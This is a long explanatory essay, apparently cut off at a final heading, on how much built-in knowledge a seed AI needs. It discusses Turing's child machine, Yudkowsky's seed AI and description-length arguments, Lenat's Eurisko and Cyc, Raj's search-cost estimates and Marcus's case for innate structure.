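# Seed AI: how much of the world must a learning machine contain before it can start to learn?

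## What a seed AI is, and three ways to measure how much it starts with

A seed AI is a starting program that its builders intend to grow into a general intelligence, partly by learning from experience and partly by improving its own design. The starting program includes everything the machine has before its first experience: its code, any knowledge the builders wrote into it, and any parameters they set in advance. The idea is attractive because nobody knows how to write an adult mind line by line, and people wouldn't have to if a machine could acquire most of its mind itself.

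People disagree about how much a seed AI must contain. On the rich-start view, a learner must already represent much of the world before it can learn effectively from one as complicated as ours. On the small-core view, a short general learning program can acquire nearly all of its knowledge from experience. On the long-search view, the program can be short, but finding it takes an enormous search. People disagree partly about the facts and partly because they measure different things.

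### Turing's child machine

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who asked in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) what it would take to program a computer that could pass for a human in typed conversation. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end, and said he would be surprised if the computer needed more than 10^9 to pass. (For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9.) He then considered writing the whole program by hand. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty workers might finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That comes to about 1.1 billion digits, which roughly matches his storage figure.

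Turing wanted something quicker, and proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook from the stationer's: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." If the mechanism was small enough, it would be easy to program, and he assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) estimates that this schooling would take less than one percent of the labour of direct programming, because it would need a fraction of one adult's time over twenty years rather than 3,000 person-years. Hall also thinks that a billion bits was probably too low a figure for the adult mind.

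Turing offered the notebook comparison as a hope, and he did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. Experimenters would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He likened this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a fix. He left open how much to build in. The child machine could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference, with definitions and propositions taking up most of its memory.

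Hall reports that by 2007, after half a century of attempts, many people in AI and cognitive science used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. Their evidence was a series of learning programs that began well and then stalled. Hall names Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which searched for new concepts and rules of thumb, as the programs that came closest to the learning people wanted. Hall accepts that these programs stalled but doubts that all such programs must, mainly because the scientific community as a whole has kept learning with no visible limit.

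### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The term itself is younger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that he coined it in 1998. In an early mailing-list exchange, Emlyn O'Regan asked whether an AI that optimises its own code needs some environment outside that code, since optimising code to become better at optimising code seemed circular and empty to him. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Seed AI* (1999) that, strictly speaking, it does not. He thought the subproblems of improving a mind were varied enough to keep the process from going in circles, as when Eurisko's rules of thumb worked on one another, though other environments would help as a source of analogies. His reply does not explain how such a machine would come to know anything about the world outside its code.

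Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gives a fuller definition of a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He describes intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts and mocks the search for one underlying principle as "physics envy". He thought a first version could be primitive without being simple, and he denied that anyone could rely on rapid growth from an unintelligent core. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* similarly says that a "seed AGI" has to be good enough to do AI research, and that a machine only intelligent enough to run a household would not set off an intelligence explosion. So in this literature "seed" describes a program's role in a process, and the program could be very large.

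Yudkowsky's 2002 paper also distinguishes weakly from strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays the same while the stock of material it works on grows. In human culture, one of his examples, each discovery makes the next one easier, but the brains that make the discoveries have hardly changed. A strongly self-improving process improves the improver itself, so a better mind makes the next round of changes.

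Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, saw no real distinction here. He suggested that the top level of an intelligent system might be a simple fixed module that picks whichever option scores best, and that better machinery underneath would help as much as a better top level. He added that cultural inventions such as the axiomatic method already change how people think. Yudkowsky replied in a mailing-list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006), that nobody can make their neurons run at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz, or make their brain a hundred times larger, just by thinking. Baum's examples do blur the line, since a person who has learned to reason from axioms is better at making improvements than before. But there is still a difference in how deep the changes can reach, and it may be large.

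Self-improvement matters less for the size of the starting program than one might think. In 2002 Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages, because a weak AI would understand only small pieces of itself. On his account, self-improvement can build on a good starting program but cannot replace one. By 2017 he preferred to talk about "capability gain" in general, and noted that Go-playing programs had improved very fast without anything he would call a seed AI.

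### Description length, inductive bias and learned state

In the 2006 message Yudkowsky also said he had stopped calling intelligence "complex", because the word explains nothing unless the speaker can say in what way the thing is complex. Description length gives the word one definite meaning. An object's description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny K, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will produce it. The first million binary digits of pi look like coin tosses, but their K is small because a short program computes them.

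Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. No general procedure computes K exactly, so people find upper bounds by compressing the object. A high K does not make an object useful or clever. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that random noise has the highest K, while small machines can produce whole universes.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some explanations over others before it sees any data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous AI researcher, gives the example of the convolutional network, long the standard network for interpreting images. It slides a small window over the picture, so moving a cat a few pixels to the left makes little difference to the result, and the network doesn't have to learn this from thousands of examples. But Hall sets out an old argument that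 faster learning requires a stronger bias, which narrows the range of things the system can learn.

The learned state is what the learner has stored after experience, such as the trained weights of a neural network. *From Simon's ant to machine learning, a parable* describes a program that guesses at a text, adjusts itself, guesses again, and does this for every text in a huge collection. This simple procedure produces a very complex model.

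The border between bias and learned state can look arbitrary. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* describes a case in which someone fills a large network with random numbers and, by extreme luck, gets exactly the weights that training would have produced. This network has learned nothing, but it contains the same information as the trained one. The only difference is when the information arrived, and in the lucky network all of it belongs to the starting program.

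A simple inequality connects the terms. Write P for the starting program, E for the complete record of its experience (including any random choices made along the way) and L for the learned state. Then

K(L) ≤ K(P) + K(E) + a small constant,

because anyone who held P and E could run the whole history again and recover L. Whatever information about the world L contains must therefore have come in through the program or through experience. A machine that only ever inspects its own code cannot get round this by thinking harder. It can still become far more capable, because K counts information and leaves out work. Perfect chess has a very short description, namely "search every line of play to the end", and no computer could carry it out.

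### Length, search cost and experience

K leaves out work, so the length of a starting program reveals little about how hard it was to find. Search cost measures that difficulty as the computation or trial and error that a person or process spent on finding the program. The combination of a ten-digit safe is only about 33 bits long, but a thief may have to try ten billion combinations to find it. Pasting an encyclopaedia into a program adds billions of bits and takes almost no effort. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, allows that a simple procedure might let an AI work out all the fine details of a mind, but guesses that it would take a huge amount of computation. His example is evolution, which took millions of years to tune the human brain.

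Another measure is how much experience the program uses once it is running. This depends on the channel that delivers the experience as well as on the learner. Turing noticed that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. At one yes-or-no signal a second, delivering a billion bits would take about 32 years. He concluded that the machine also needed other channels, such as a language for giving it orders.

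*Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (Raj, 2012), a short preprint, gives separate symbols to length, experience and search. An agent's start size is its length in bits before learning, including all its data. Its learning cost is the energy, time and other resources it uses for exploration before it can achieve a given set of goals. The evolution cost is the resources that blind variation and testing use to produce an agent that can learn those goals efficiently. Raj hypothesizes, but does not prove, that efficient learning requires pieces of information about the environment, which he calls microconcepts, and that an agent without the right ones can get them only by evolutionary search.

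His estimate of the search cost works as follows. Suppose the smallest efficient learner has C bits, and evolution finds them R at a time. In each generation it tries all 2^R combinations of the next R bits, and it tests each one by letting the agent learn in the environment, which takes longer as the agent grows. Adding up the generations gives a total of about

½ × 2^R × (C/R) × (the cost of one full education).

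Raj sets C at 400 million bits, which is within the usual range for useful information in the human genome. Raj also assumes a 25-year education, an R of 30, and a billion agents living at once. These values give about 13 million generations with an average upbringing of 12.5 years, or around 170 million years in total. An agent that starts with the 400 million bits needs only the 25 years of education.

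The contrast depends heavily on the assumptions. Raj picked R so that 2^R would match his population of a billion agents. With an R of 20, the total number of agent-years falls nearly seven-hundredfold. He also grants that the smallest program able to learn as a human does could differ greatly in size from the genome. The calculation remains useful because it shows that a program of only 50 megabytes (400 million bits) can still take an immense number of agent-years to find.

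The rich-start view is that the seed must be long, and its defenders usually add that no practical amount of experience can make up for a short one. Defenders of the small core reply that the seed can be short if it gets plenty of experience. The costly-seed view is also that the seed can be short, but that it takes a lot of search.

### What "a large fraction of the world's complexity" could mean

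The boldest version of the rich-start view is that a seed AI must already contain a large fraction of the world's complexity. This claim seems to have no standard statement, so any exact version is a reconstruction, and much depends on what total the fraction is measured against.

The sensible denominator for the fraction is the world model that a competent agent ends up with, which includes the objects, causes, people, places and skills it needs for what it does. The universe in full detail is too large a denominator. A record of every particle's position would be so much bigger than any brain or computer that every mind would hold a share close to zero, and the claim would rule out human beings. The universe's shortest description doesn't work either. If the laws of physics and the initial conditions are simple, a learner could have that whole description built in and still be unable to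 find its way around a house.

Call that model W, and write K(W | P) for the number of further bits that someone who already holds the starting program P would need in order to produce W. The share of the model that the program supplies is then

(K(W) − K(W | P)) / K(W).

This measure is near zero if the program P contains nothing about the world and near one if P contains the whole model. The length of P alone would be misleading if P contained a lot of irrelevant code.

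Raj's definitions lead to a similar fraction, tied to a set of goals. He defines the sizes of the smallest agent that can already achieve the goals and the smallest agent that can learn to achieve them efficiently. An agent that can already achieve the goals has nothing to learn, so the smallest efficient learner is never larger than the smallest competent agent. Dividing the learner's size by the competent agent's size gives the fraction that the bold claim is about. Raj's principles imply that both sizes tend to grow as the goals widen, but they don't determine the ratio. They could all be true whether the learner is 90% of the competent agent's size or 0.001%. An argument that a learner must start with some knowledge of its world therefore doesn't show that it must start with most of it.

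The commonly used estimates are also too imprecise to settle the ratio. If the starting program has 400 million bits, its share is at most four percent when the adult's knowledge fills the lowest of the brain capacities Turing mentioned, and less than one part in two million when it fills the highest. Storage capacity is also only a rough measure of the description length of what a brain has stored.

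### Cannot start, too slow, or outcompeted

Even with the fraction fixed, "must" can mean several things. The strongest claim is that a machine cannot begin to learn at all unless it starts with rich content. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* comes near this when it argues that AI has to understand the world as a child does before it can go further. But it proposes training AI in simulated environments to give it that understanding, so the machine would still learn what a child knows. In principle, one machine that starts with little and learns a great deal would refute the strongest claim. Without such a machine, the relevant evidence is mathematical, including a theorem by Shane Legg about how complex a powerful predictor has to be.

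Raj makes a milder claim, that learning can begin but is hopelessly slow. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* defends a version of this claim, arguing that each inference builds on earlier ones and that a learner with no stored abstractions can't skip any steps. The essay expects training to be slow and wasteful, but it doesn't conclude that small starts are hopeless, and it notes that language models start with very little and get nearly all their knowledge from training. Testing the claim requires measuring how much data, computation and time real learners use, and setting a limit beyond which learning counts as hopelessly slow. Raj includes such a limit in his definition, which says that an agent learns efficiently if its median resource use stays under a target set in advance for the goals in question. Whether an agent meets this definition can therefore depend on the target chosen.

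The claim can also be about competition. A small learner might manage on its own but still lose to rivals that began with more knowledge, because they keep ahead of it, take the resources it needs or shut it down. For example, a machine that needs twenty years of schooling might be a great success without competitors, but worthless if someone else's machine needs only two. This kind of claim includes Hall's argument that a lone self-improving machine would do better to trade with the world economy than to try to outgrow it. Measuring a single learner in a laboratory can't test this version. We also need to know how fast its rivals improve, whether it can copy or buy what they know, and whether anyone protects it while it learns.

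## The case that a learner must start with a rich picture of the world

Defenders of the rich-start view come from different fields and have no agreed statement of it, but their points form one argument. Too many explanations fit raw experience, so a learner needs some way to choose among them. It also needs concepts to notice what matters, and it can attach new knowledge only to what it already knows. A system will therefore learn slowly if it knows little, and hardly at all if it knows nothing.

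### From raw experience to slow learning

Simple counting supports the claim that experience fits too many explanations. Suppose a learner has to predict a yes-or-no outcome from twenty yes-or-no features. The features can combine in about a million ways (2^20 = 1,048,576). A complete rule gives an answer for every combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. Each time the learner sees the outcome for a new combination, it can eliminate half of the remaining rules. But for any combination it hasn't seen, exactly half of the remaining rules predict yes and half predict no. A learner that treats all rules as equally likely could therefore see a million combinations and still predict the outcome of the next new one no better than chance.

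In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) draws a similar lesson from David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. Any learner therefore has to start with an algorithm that suits some problems better than others. This proves that a learner needs a bias, but not that the bias must consist of knowledge about the world, since a general preference for simple rules is also a bias.

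The case for rich content depends more on concepts. A camera delivers brightness values, with no labels for objects or falls. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that the changing patterns on a falling apple reveal a three-dimensional world only to someone who already understands how light interacts with objects. Marcus cites the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who found it hard to see how anyone could acquire abstractions such as objects, sets and places by learning associations.

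The computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, finds the same difficulty in language. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," the word "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat thought that a few facts about police and demonstrators make such cases trivial, while word statistics could not settle them. Language models trained on text now handle these sentences routinely, so he was wrong about statistics. But the models absorb a great deal about police and demonstrators during training, so his claim that understanding requires knowledge still stands.

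Lenat (1989) says in *When Will Machines Learn?* that most learning happens "at the fringe of what we already know". People extend what they know by analogy. For example, someone who understands vaccination can ask whether armies have an equivalent, but a system that knows nothing about vaccination can't. Lenat concludes that the more one knows, the more and the faster one can learn, and that learning on a human scale requires knowledge on a human scale.

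He gives no formula, and the cost of a small start depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the speed of learning is proportional to the amount known, K, then

dK/dt = rK, and growing from K₀ to K₁ takes ln(K₁/K₀)/r.

On this curve, a system that starts with 10,000 facts is only about ten doublings behind one that starts with ten million. But suppose knowledge helps more than proportionally, with dK/dt = rK². Reaching a very large K then takes about 1/(rK₀), so a system with a thousandth of the knowledge takes a thousand times as long. Under both equations, a system that starts at exactly zero stays there forever. But if we add a small constant to either equation, for learning that needs no prior knowledge, the system can start from zero. So the argument makes it plausible that an ignorant system would learn slowly, but to show that it can't begin at all, the argument would have to rule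 out any learning without prior knowledge.

Lenat saw two ways to give a machine human-scale knowledge. One was to work out all the instincts, drives and predispositions that evolution built into newborns, put them in a machine with a suitable body, and let it live in the world for years, bumping into walls and going to kindergarten. The other was to write the knowledge in by hand. Either way, he expected the machine to learn from books and teachers after that. His threshold therefore applies to what a machine must know before it can learn in this ordinary way, and a much smaller starting program might reach that threshold through experience in the world.

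### Eurisko and Cyc

Lenat took this lesson from his own programs. AM, which worked in mathematics, stalled once it had exhausted what its initial heuristics, or rules of thumb, could find. In *EURISKO*, Lenat blamed AM's inability to discover new heuristics, and he built Eurisko to learn heuristics as well as concepts. Its most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets of ships. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) describes how Lenat gave Eurisko the game's massive rulebook and ran it on dozens of machines at the Xerox PARC laboratory to find the best way to win. Eurisko won with unconventional tactics.

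In 1989 Lenat said that such programs stall because they know too little, and that even Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. In late 1984 he and Mary Shepherd had started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write down the knowledge that a newspaper writer can assume every reader has. He estimated that this came to tens of millions of facts, rules, stories and the like. Cyc includes facts that textbooks and encyclopaedias rarely state. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

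Writing them down was harder than listing facts. The statement about noses is false in total darkness, and the one about hearts is false during surgery, so Lenat's team had to file each statement under the contexts in which it holds. They first gave statements numbers for how certain they were, then dropped most of the numbers because dozens of people were making them up. They also gave up on finding one general theory of time or causality, and wrote several partial theories to cover the common cases.

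Lenat reported in 1989 that each new fact took less work to add as Cyc grew. The early work was laborious because Cyc's builders could not enter a concept such as "lays eggs in water" until they had entered eggs and water. This is some evidence that new knowledge attaches to old, although the people adding the facts already understood them.

Cyc then had about half a million entries. Lenat expected it to have about five million by mid-1990 and fifty million by the end of 1994. At about that point, it would become cheaper for Cyc to learn mostly by itself, partly from online texts. He jokingly gave 1 September 1994 as the exact date when machines would learn.

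In November 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms, plus millions more that it had inferred and stored. The work had taken 100 person-years, which is about 10,000 axioms per person-year, or one every twelve minutes of working time. At that rate, fifty million axioms would have taken 5,000 person-years, more than the 3,000 that Turing's sixty programmers would have needed to write an adult mind by hand, though the 1989 entries and the 1995 axioms may not be comparable units. Lenat also called the exact count a red herring, since one general rule about professions had saved his team from writing a million statements such as "doctors are rarely plumbers".

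He still described Cyc as moving towards the point where it could support learning, and said his hopes for the next ten years were very high. The changeover he had forecast did not happen in those years. By 2019 his case was less one-sided. Lenat (2019) told a conference audience that statistics and logic were two ways to power an AI, each with strengths and weaknesses, and that people could make them work together. He listed a low start-up cost among the strengths of statistics.

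### What Cyc's failure refutes

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about Cyc when they debated AI in 2008. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc. He thought Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people search a huge space of possibilities quickly. Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it.

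Hanson concluded that researchers overrate architecture, the general machinery of a mind, and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He thought researchers were too comfortable starting every project from scratch and should build on a shared store of knowledge. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had written in 1993 that content was the bottleneck and that someone had to "bite the Content bullet". Hanson granted that people could object to many of Cyc's choices, including its logic-like language and its secrecy, but said any project of that size would attract such complaints. He also accepted that Cyc still seemed to contain only a small fraction of common sense.

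Hanson also offered a test. If knowledge matters as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's store and translate it into their own formats. His critics answered that no large independent project had done so. They also questioned whether Cyc contained knowledge at all. It is far easier to write a book of Go problems that helps a keen human player than to write a program that plays as well, they said, so most of the difficulty must lie in the machinery that uses the book. (No program played Go at a strong amateur level at the time, so the example has aged, though its point about books and readers doesn't depend on the date.)

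Yudkowsky had already given the best version of this objection in 2002. He imagined researchers who don't know how addition works and try to build an adding machine by listing facts, such as "twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven". For numbers of 32 binary digits, the complete list would have about eighteen billion billion entries. The researchers need only a short procedure for adding and carrying digits, but they might conclude that arithmetic requires a vast store of common sense. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was partly unfair to AI researchers and didn't prove that they had made this mistake. It still shows that a huge list of missing facts can result from a missing mechanism. If that is true of Lenat's tens of millions of items, they measure how much a person can say about the world and reveal little about how much a learner has to start with.

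Cyc's record is strong evidence against the claim that about a million hand-written axioms in a logical language will get a machine to the point of teaching itself. Lenat had predicted when this would happen, and Cyc missed the date. The wider claim that learners need content could still be true, because the failure has several other possible explanations. A million axioms may have been too few, the axioms may have been meaningless without senses to connect them to things, or Cyc may have lacked a good enough learning procedure. Neither Cyc nor Eurisko tested a lot of knowledge together with a strong way of learning, because Cyc had no strong way of learning and Eurisko, which learned inventively, had very little knowledge. But defenders of the wider claim can't explain every failure by asking for more content, because then no evidence could ever count against it.

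### Intelligence as many interdependent parts

In 2002, Yudkowsky described the mind as many interdependent parts. His view supports a different kind of rich start, in which the seed needs elaborate machinery more than it needs facts. He compared the parts to organs. Removing the heart stops the whole body from working rather than making it less efficient, and he expected a design that keeps only logic or only parallel processing to fail in the same way.

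He illustrated this by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges. In under a second, his mind had apparently picked out shape as the relevant part of "triangular", turned a flat figure into a solid one, registered that sharp glass is dangerous and smoothed the edges. He didn't offer this as evidence, but it suggests how much a program leaves out if it represents a light bulb as a label with links to other labels. He argued that if someone replaced all the labels in such a program with random names, nobody could work out which had meant "hamburger" and which "chair".

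Yudkowsky expected AI designers to simplify the design of the human mind and urged them to do it nervously. Evidence from brain damage, for example, suggested that people use the brain's machinery for recognising faces to acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise too. A designer who left it out of an early AI because it looked like a human peculiarity might therefore lose something general.

By 2006 Yudkowsky had given up "complexity" as an explanation and withdrawn part of the argument. He thought calling intelligence complex had been the right mistake to make, because it drove him to study many subjects. He still considered the 2002 paper a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. So its specific proposals about human minds can still be tested, but they don't show that every mind must have as many parts as ours.

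The same message separates machinery from knowledge more clearly than the 2002 paper had. A giant lookup table is a simple process that can hold an enormous amount of knowledge. Inventing a sorting method takes a complex process but very little specific knowledge, since the programmer doesn't need to know which items will be sorted. Yudkowsky put more weight on machinery. Telling a person to try to falsify their theories may teach them something important, but carving the same words on a rock achieves nothing, because the rock has no machinery to use them. On this view, Lenat was giving knowledge to a system that lacked the machinery to use it, and a seed could be rich without containing much of what his team typed in.

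Richard Loosemore took the worry about simplification further in a 2008 debate on a mailing list for researchers in artificial general intelligence. He imagined a mind made of small concept-building units that fight one another, fall asleep, produce new units and become obsessed with their neighbours. From outside, their behaviour might look 99 percent orderly, with each unit apparently standing for a concept such as "chair". That would tempt an engineer to build a tidy version and add the last one percent later, which Loosemore thought could be hopeless because the mechanisms that make the system work might bear no relation to the effects they produce. The engineer would have to search through every possible mechanism without a guide. An earlier mailing-list message, *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, compares the mistake to covering a gently curved surface with a pattern made for a flat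 one, which looks right in each small patch but can't cover the whole.

Loosemore presented this as a risk, not a certainty, and said nobody could work out in advance how large it was. His remedy was to stay as close as possible to the human design. He also said his theory would predict AI's fifty years of failure, but slow computers, too little data or too little built-in knowledge would also have led to failure. His argument doesn't settle how long the starting program has to be. A few short rules can produce chaotic behaviour that nobody can predict, so the working design could be short and still very hard to find. That fits the costly-seed view at least as well as the rich-start view. His dilemma also applies mainly to people who design concepts by hand, which builders of large neural networks don't do.

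### Marcus's formula

Facts and machinery are not the only things a builder can put in at the start. Marcus writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting connections after a reward. Marcus argues that r, like a, can never be zero. Any learner has to encode its input somehow, and the encoding affects what it can learn easily. Everyone therefore accepts some starting equipment, and the dispute is over how much.

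In a debate at New York University in October 2017, Marcus proposed ten elements that an AI might need from the start:

- representations of objects;
- structured representations like those of algebra;
- operations over variables;
- a distinction between a kind of thing and its individual instances;
- a capacity to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals;
- a way to represent what an object allows one to do with it;
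- the idea that things are connected in space and time;
- causality;
- translational invariance, which lets a system recognise the same thing in a different position;
- a capacity to weigh costs against benefits.

Marcus later thought he should have added time, and perhaps the ability to infer what others intend, to his list of ten things a learner needs innately. He based the list partly on Spelke's research into the "core knowledge" of infants. His opponent in the debate was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Marcus reports that when the moderator pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun said none of the ten needed to be innate and proposed no alternatives.

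Marcus finds this odd, because LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional network, builds in translational invariance. LeCun wrote in 1989 that a network generalises better as its designers build in more knowledge of the task. But later experience supports LeCun's 2017 position on translational invariance. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* notes that the transformer, a network design that assumes much less about images, has largely replaced the convolutional network. The essay also cites evidence that transformers learn similar structures during training.

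Marcus calls his positive case the weaker part of his argument, because he knew of no systematic search for innate knowledge that helps with many kinds of problem. He also warns against generalising from success on narrow tasks. A small set of built-in tools may be enough for board games, as in AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, but not for language or dealing with people.

Most of the ten elements Marcus proposes as innate are formats or general abilities, and they contain hardly any facts about the world. Some would take very little space. A programmer can specify convolution in a few lines, and ordinary programming languages come with variables. Nobody knows how long a working account of causality would be, or of what objects allow us to do, so the total could still be large. But someone could accept the whole list and still believe that a learner gets almost all its knowledge from experience.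 Marcus's case for innateness therefore gives little support to the claim that a seed AI must contain a large fraction of the world's complexity.

### The argument against zero-knowledge intelligence

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a machine with no prior knowledge could not infer everything from almost no data, however well it learned, because data contain only a limited amount of information. For example, if someone with three siblings says that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third. The essay responds to Yudkowsky's remark that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

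The essay mainly argues that finding an answer can take far too long even when the data determine it. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through a few hundred cities, but every known method that guarantees finding that route takes an impractical amount of computation in the hardest cases. The author grants that this doesn't prove learning is equally hard. Readers added that good approximate methods can handle millions of cities and usually come within two or three percent of the best route. A learner may likewise need only a good approximation. The author answers that no single shortcut works everywhere, so a learner needs some way to choose among shortcuts, which again requires knowledge.

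According to the essay, the machine could start with a bias that happened to suit physics, but such a bias would count as built-in knowledge that had to come from somewhere. A designer who already knew the physics might have put it there, but then we would have to explain how the designer learned it. This reasoning shows that someone or something has to acquire the knowledge. It doesn't show that the learner must have it at the start, since the learner can acquire it using data and computation.

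The author accepts this but disagrees with Lenat, arguing that people are bad at building the right structure by hand and do better to let it emerge through training. A reader objected that a human starts with less than a gigabyte of DNA. The author admitted that this was surprisingly small and said learning systems might be smaller than the essay had envisaged, but suspected that the process that turns DNA into a person adds more information.

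### The kind of world the argument needs

How much a slow start matters depends on the learner's surroundings. The rich-start view assumes a world with a great many things to notice. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible versions, so a learner can't see them all. In a world with five switches and a lamp, it could try all 32 settings in a minute and would need no concepts.

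The view also assumes that the learner sees only part of what matters. Cyc's entry about noses and hearts is a small example, because someone who has only seen people from outside has to infer that they have hearts. Intentions and past events also have to be inferred. In Go, the whole state of the game is visible, and Marcus notes that this makes such games especially suited to brute force and large amounts of data. When much is hidden, different causes can produce the same observations, and prior knowledge helps the learner choose among the possible causes.

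Finally, the view assumes that mistakes do serious harm. Marcus's example is the baby ibex on a cliff, which is better off with a few reliable instincts than with a flexible brain that needs many life-threatening lessons. He adds that a robot could learn to walk by experience, but there could be advantages in having it leave the factory already able to walk. Both examples give a designer a reason to build in an ability, but they don't show that a learner couldn't acquire it. A simulator or a protective parent can also make the lessons much less dangerous. Lenat's imagined machine child, for example, gets years of nurture and is allowed to bump into walls.

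## The case that a small general core is enough

Defenders of a small core can accept that a capable mind knows an enormous amount. They think a program can learn all this from the world, so it needs to start with only a good way to learn. They add that similar regularities turn up in many domains, so one method can work in all of them, and that a core able to improve itself need not be very capable at first.

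The world can supply enough data. Turing's pupil, taught only by reward and punishment at one signal a second, needed about 32 years to receive a billion bits. A camera that sends a million bits a second delivers a billion in about 17 minutes. Most of those bits are redundant, but even if only one in a thousand is new, a billion new bits arrive in under two weeks.

A method with no facts in it can also go a long way. Take the learner with twenty yes-or-no features, which could see a million combinations and still have to guess the next one. Suppose it considers only rules that depend on at most two of the features. There are 190 pairs of features and 16 possible rules for each pair, so it has at most 3,040 candidates. Any two different candidates disagree on at least a quarter of all combinations, so each random example has at least one chance in four of exposing a wrong one. After fifty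 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate survives is below

3,040 × (3/4)^50, or less than 1 in 500.

This bias contains nothing about apples, police or demonstrators. It works only if the true rule depends on just a few features, and defenders of the small core are betting that much of the world is like that.

The claim about self-improvement is less secure. It depends on how much a poor start slows later learning, and even Yudkowsky didn't count on rapid growth from an unintelligent core.

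### How a short program can become something vast

Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* answers the argument that a small core can't grow by thinking alone. By the earlier inequality, a closed system without a source of randomness can't increase its description length. (Describing the system at a particular step also requires the step number, but even for step one trillion that adds only about 40 bits.) Anyone who treats description length as a measure of ability will then conclude that a machine can grow only by taking in complexity from outside.

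To show what the measure leaves out, Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth. The program makes the organisms compete and prints the winner. The winner may be as intricate as any animal, yet its description need be no longer than the program, because running the program produces the winner. Likewise, if the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, so does everything that happens under them, taken as a whole. The 500-bit figure is only an illustration, and the example assumes that the universe's initial state needs little or no description of its own.

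Earth alone has a much longer description than the universe that contains it, because the laws of physics would generate every planet, and a description of only this one would also have to specify where to find it. Much of what a seed AI has to learn is local in the same way, so a learner with the laws of physics built in could still get lost in a house. A seed can leave out such local facts only if it has senses to learn them with.

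The technical form of the argument uses the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can solve it for all programs, and each solver can fully handle programs only up to a certain size, which is at most roughly its own. Critics infer that a mind has to increase its description length to solve harder problems. Yudkowsky replies that this doesn't follow, because the limit is only an upper bound, and raising it doesn't by itself make a mind able to solve more.

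He also thought real machines would stay far below the ceiling, and said it would astonish him if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the problem for every machine with up to 50. Readers pointed out that such a machine exists. It writes down a number at least as large as the longest running time of any 50-state machine that stops, then runs the machine being tested for that many steps. If the tested machine is still going, it will never stop. But nobody has a reliable way to find this 500-state machine, or to recognise it if given it. The correction therefore shows that a short program can exist and still be of little use to people who need to find it.

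Yudkowsky's main illustration is a 400-bit program that runs a whole universe, in which life evolves and a civilisation eventually spreads across galaxies. Measured by description length, everything the civilisation learns counts as 400 bits. A single human brain has a longer description, but nobody would call it more powerful than the civilisation. So a fixed description length puts no practical limit on what a system can do.

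An agent with senses isn't a closed system, so experience can add to its description length. Yudkowsky thinks the senses contribute little to mathematics, because a closed system with unlimited memory could write out every experience it might have and its own reaction to each. The senses do tell the agent where in the universe it is. He also accepts that a learner needs some prior before it can learn from anything. In his imagined universe, the first minds get theirs from natural selection, whose only rule is to keep what works. All this shows what is possible with unlimited computation, but a builder has much less.

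### Architecture before content

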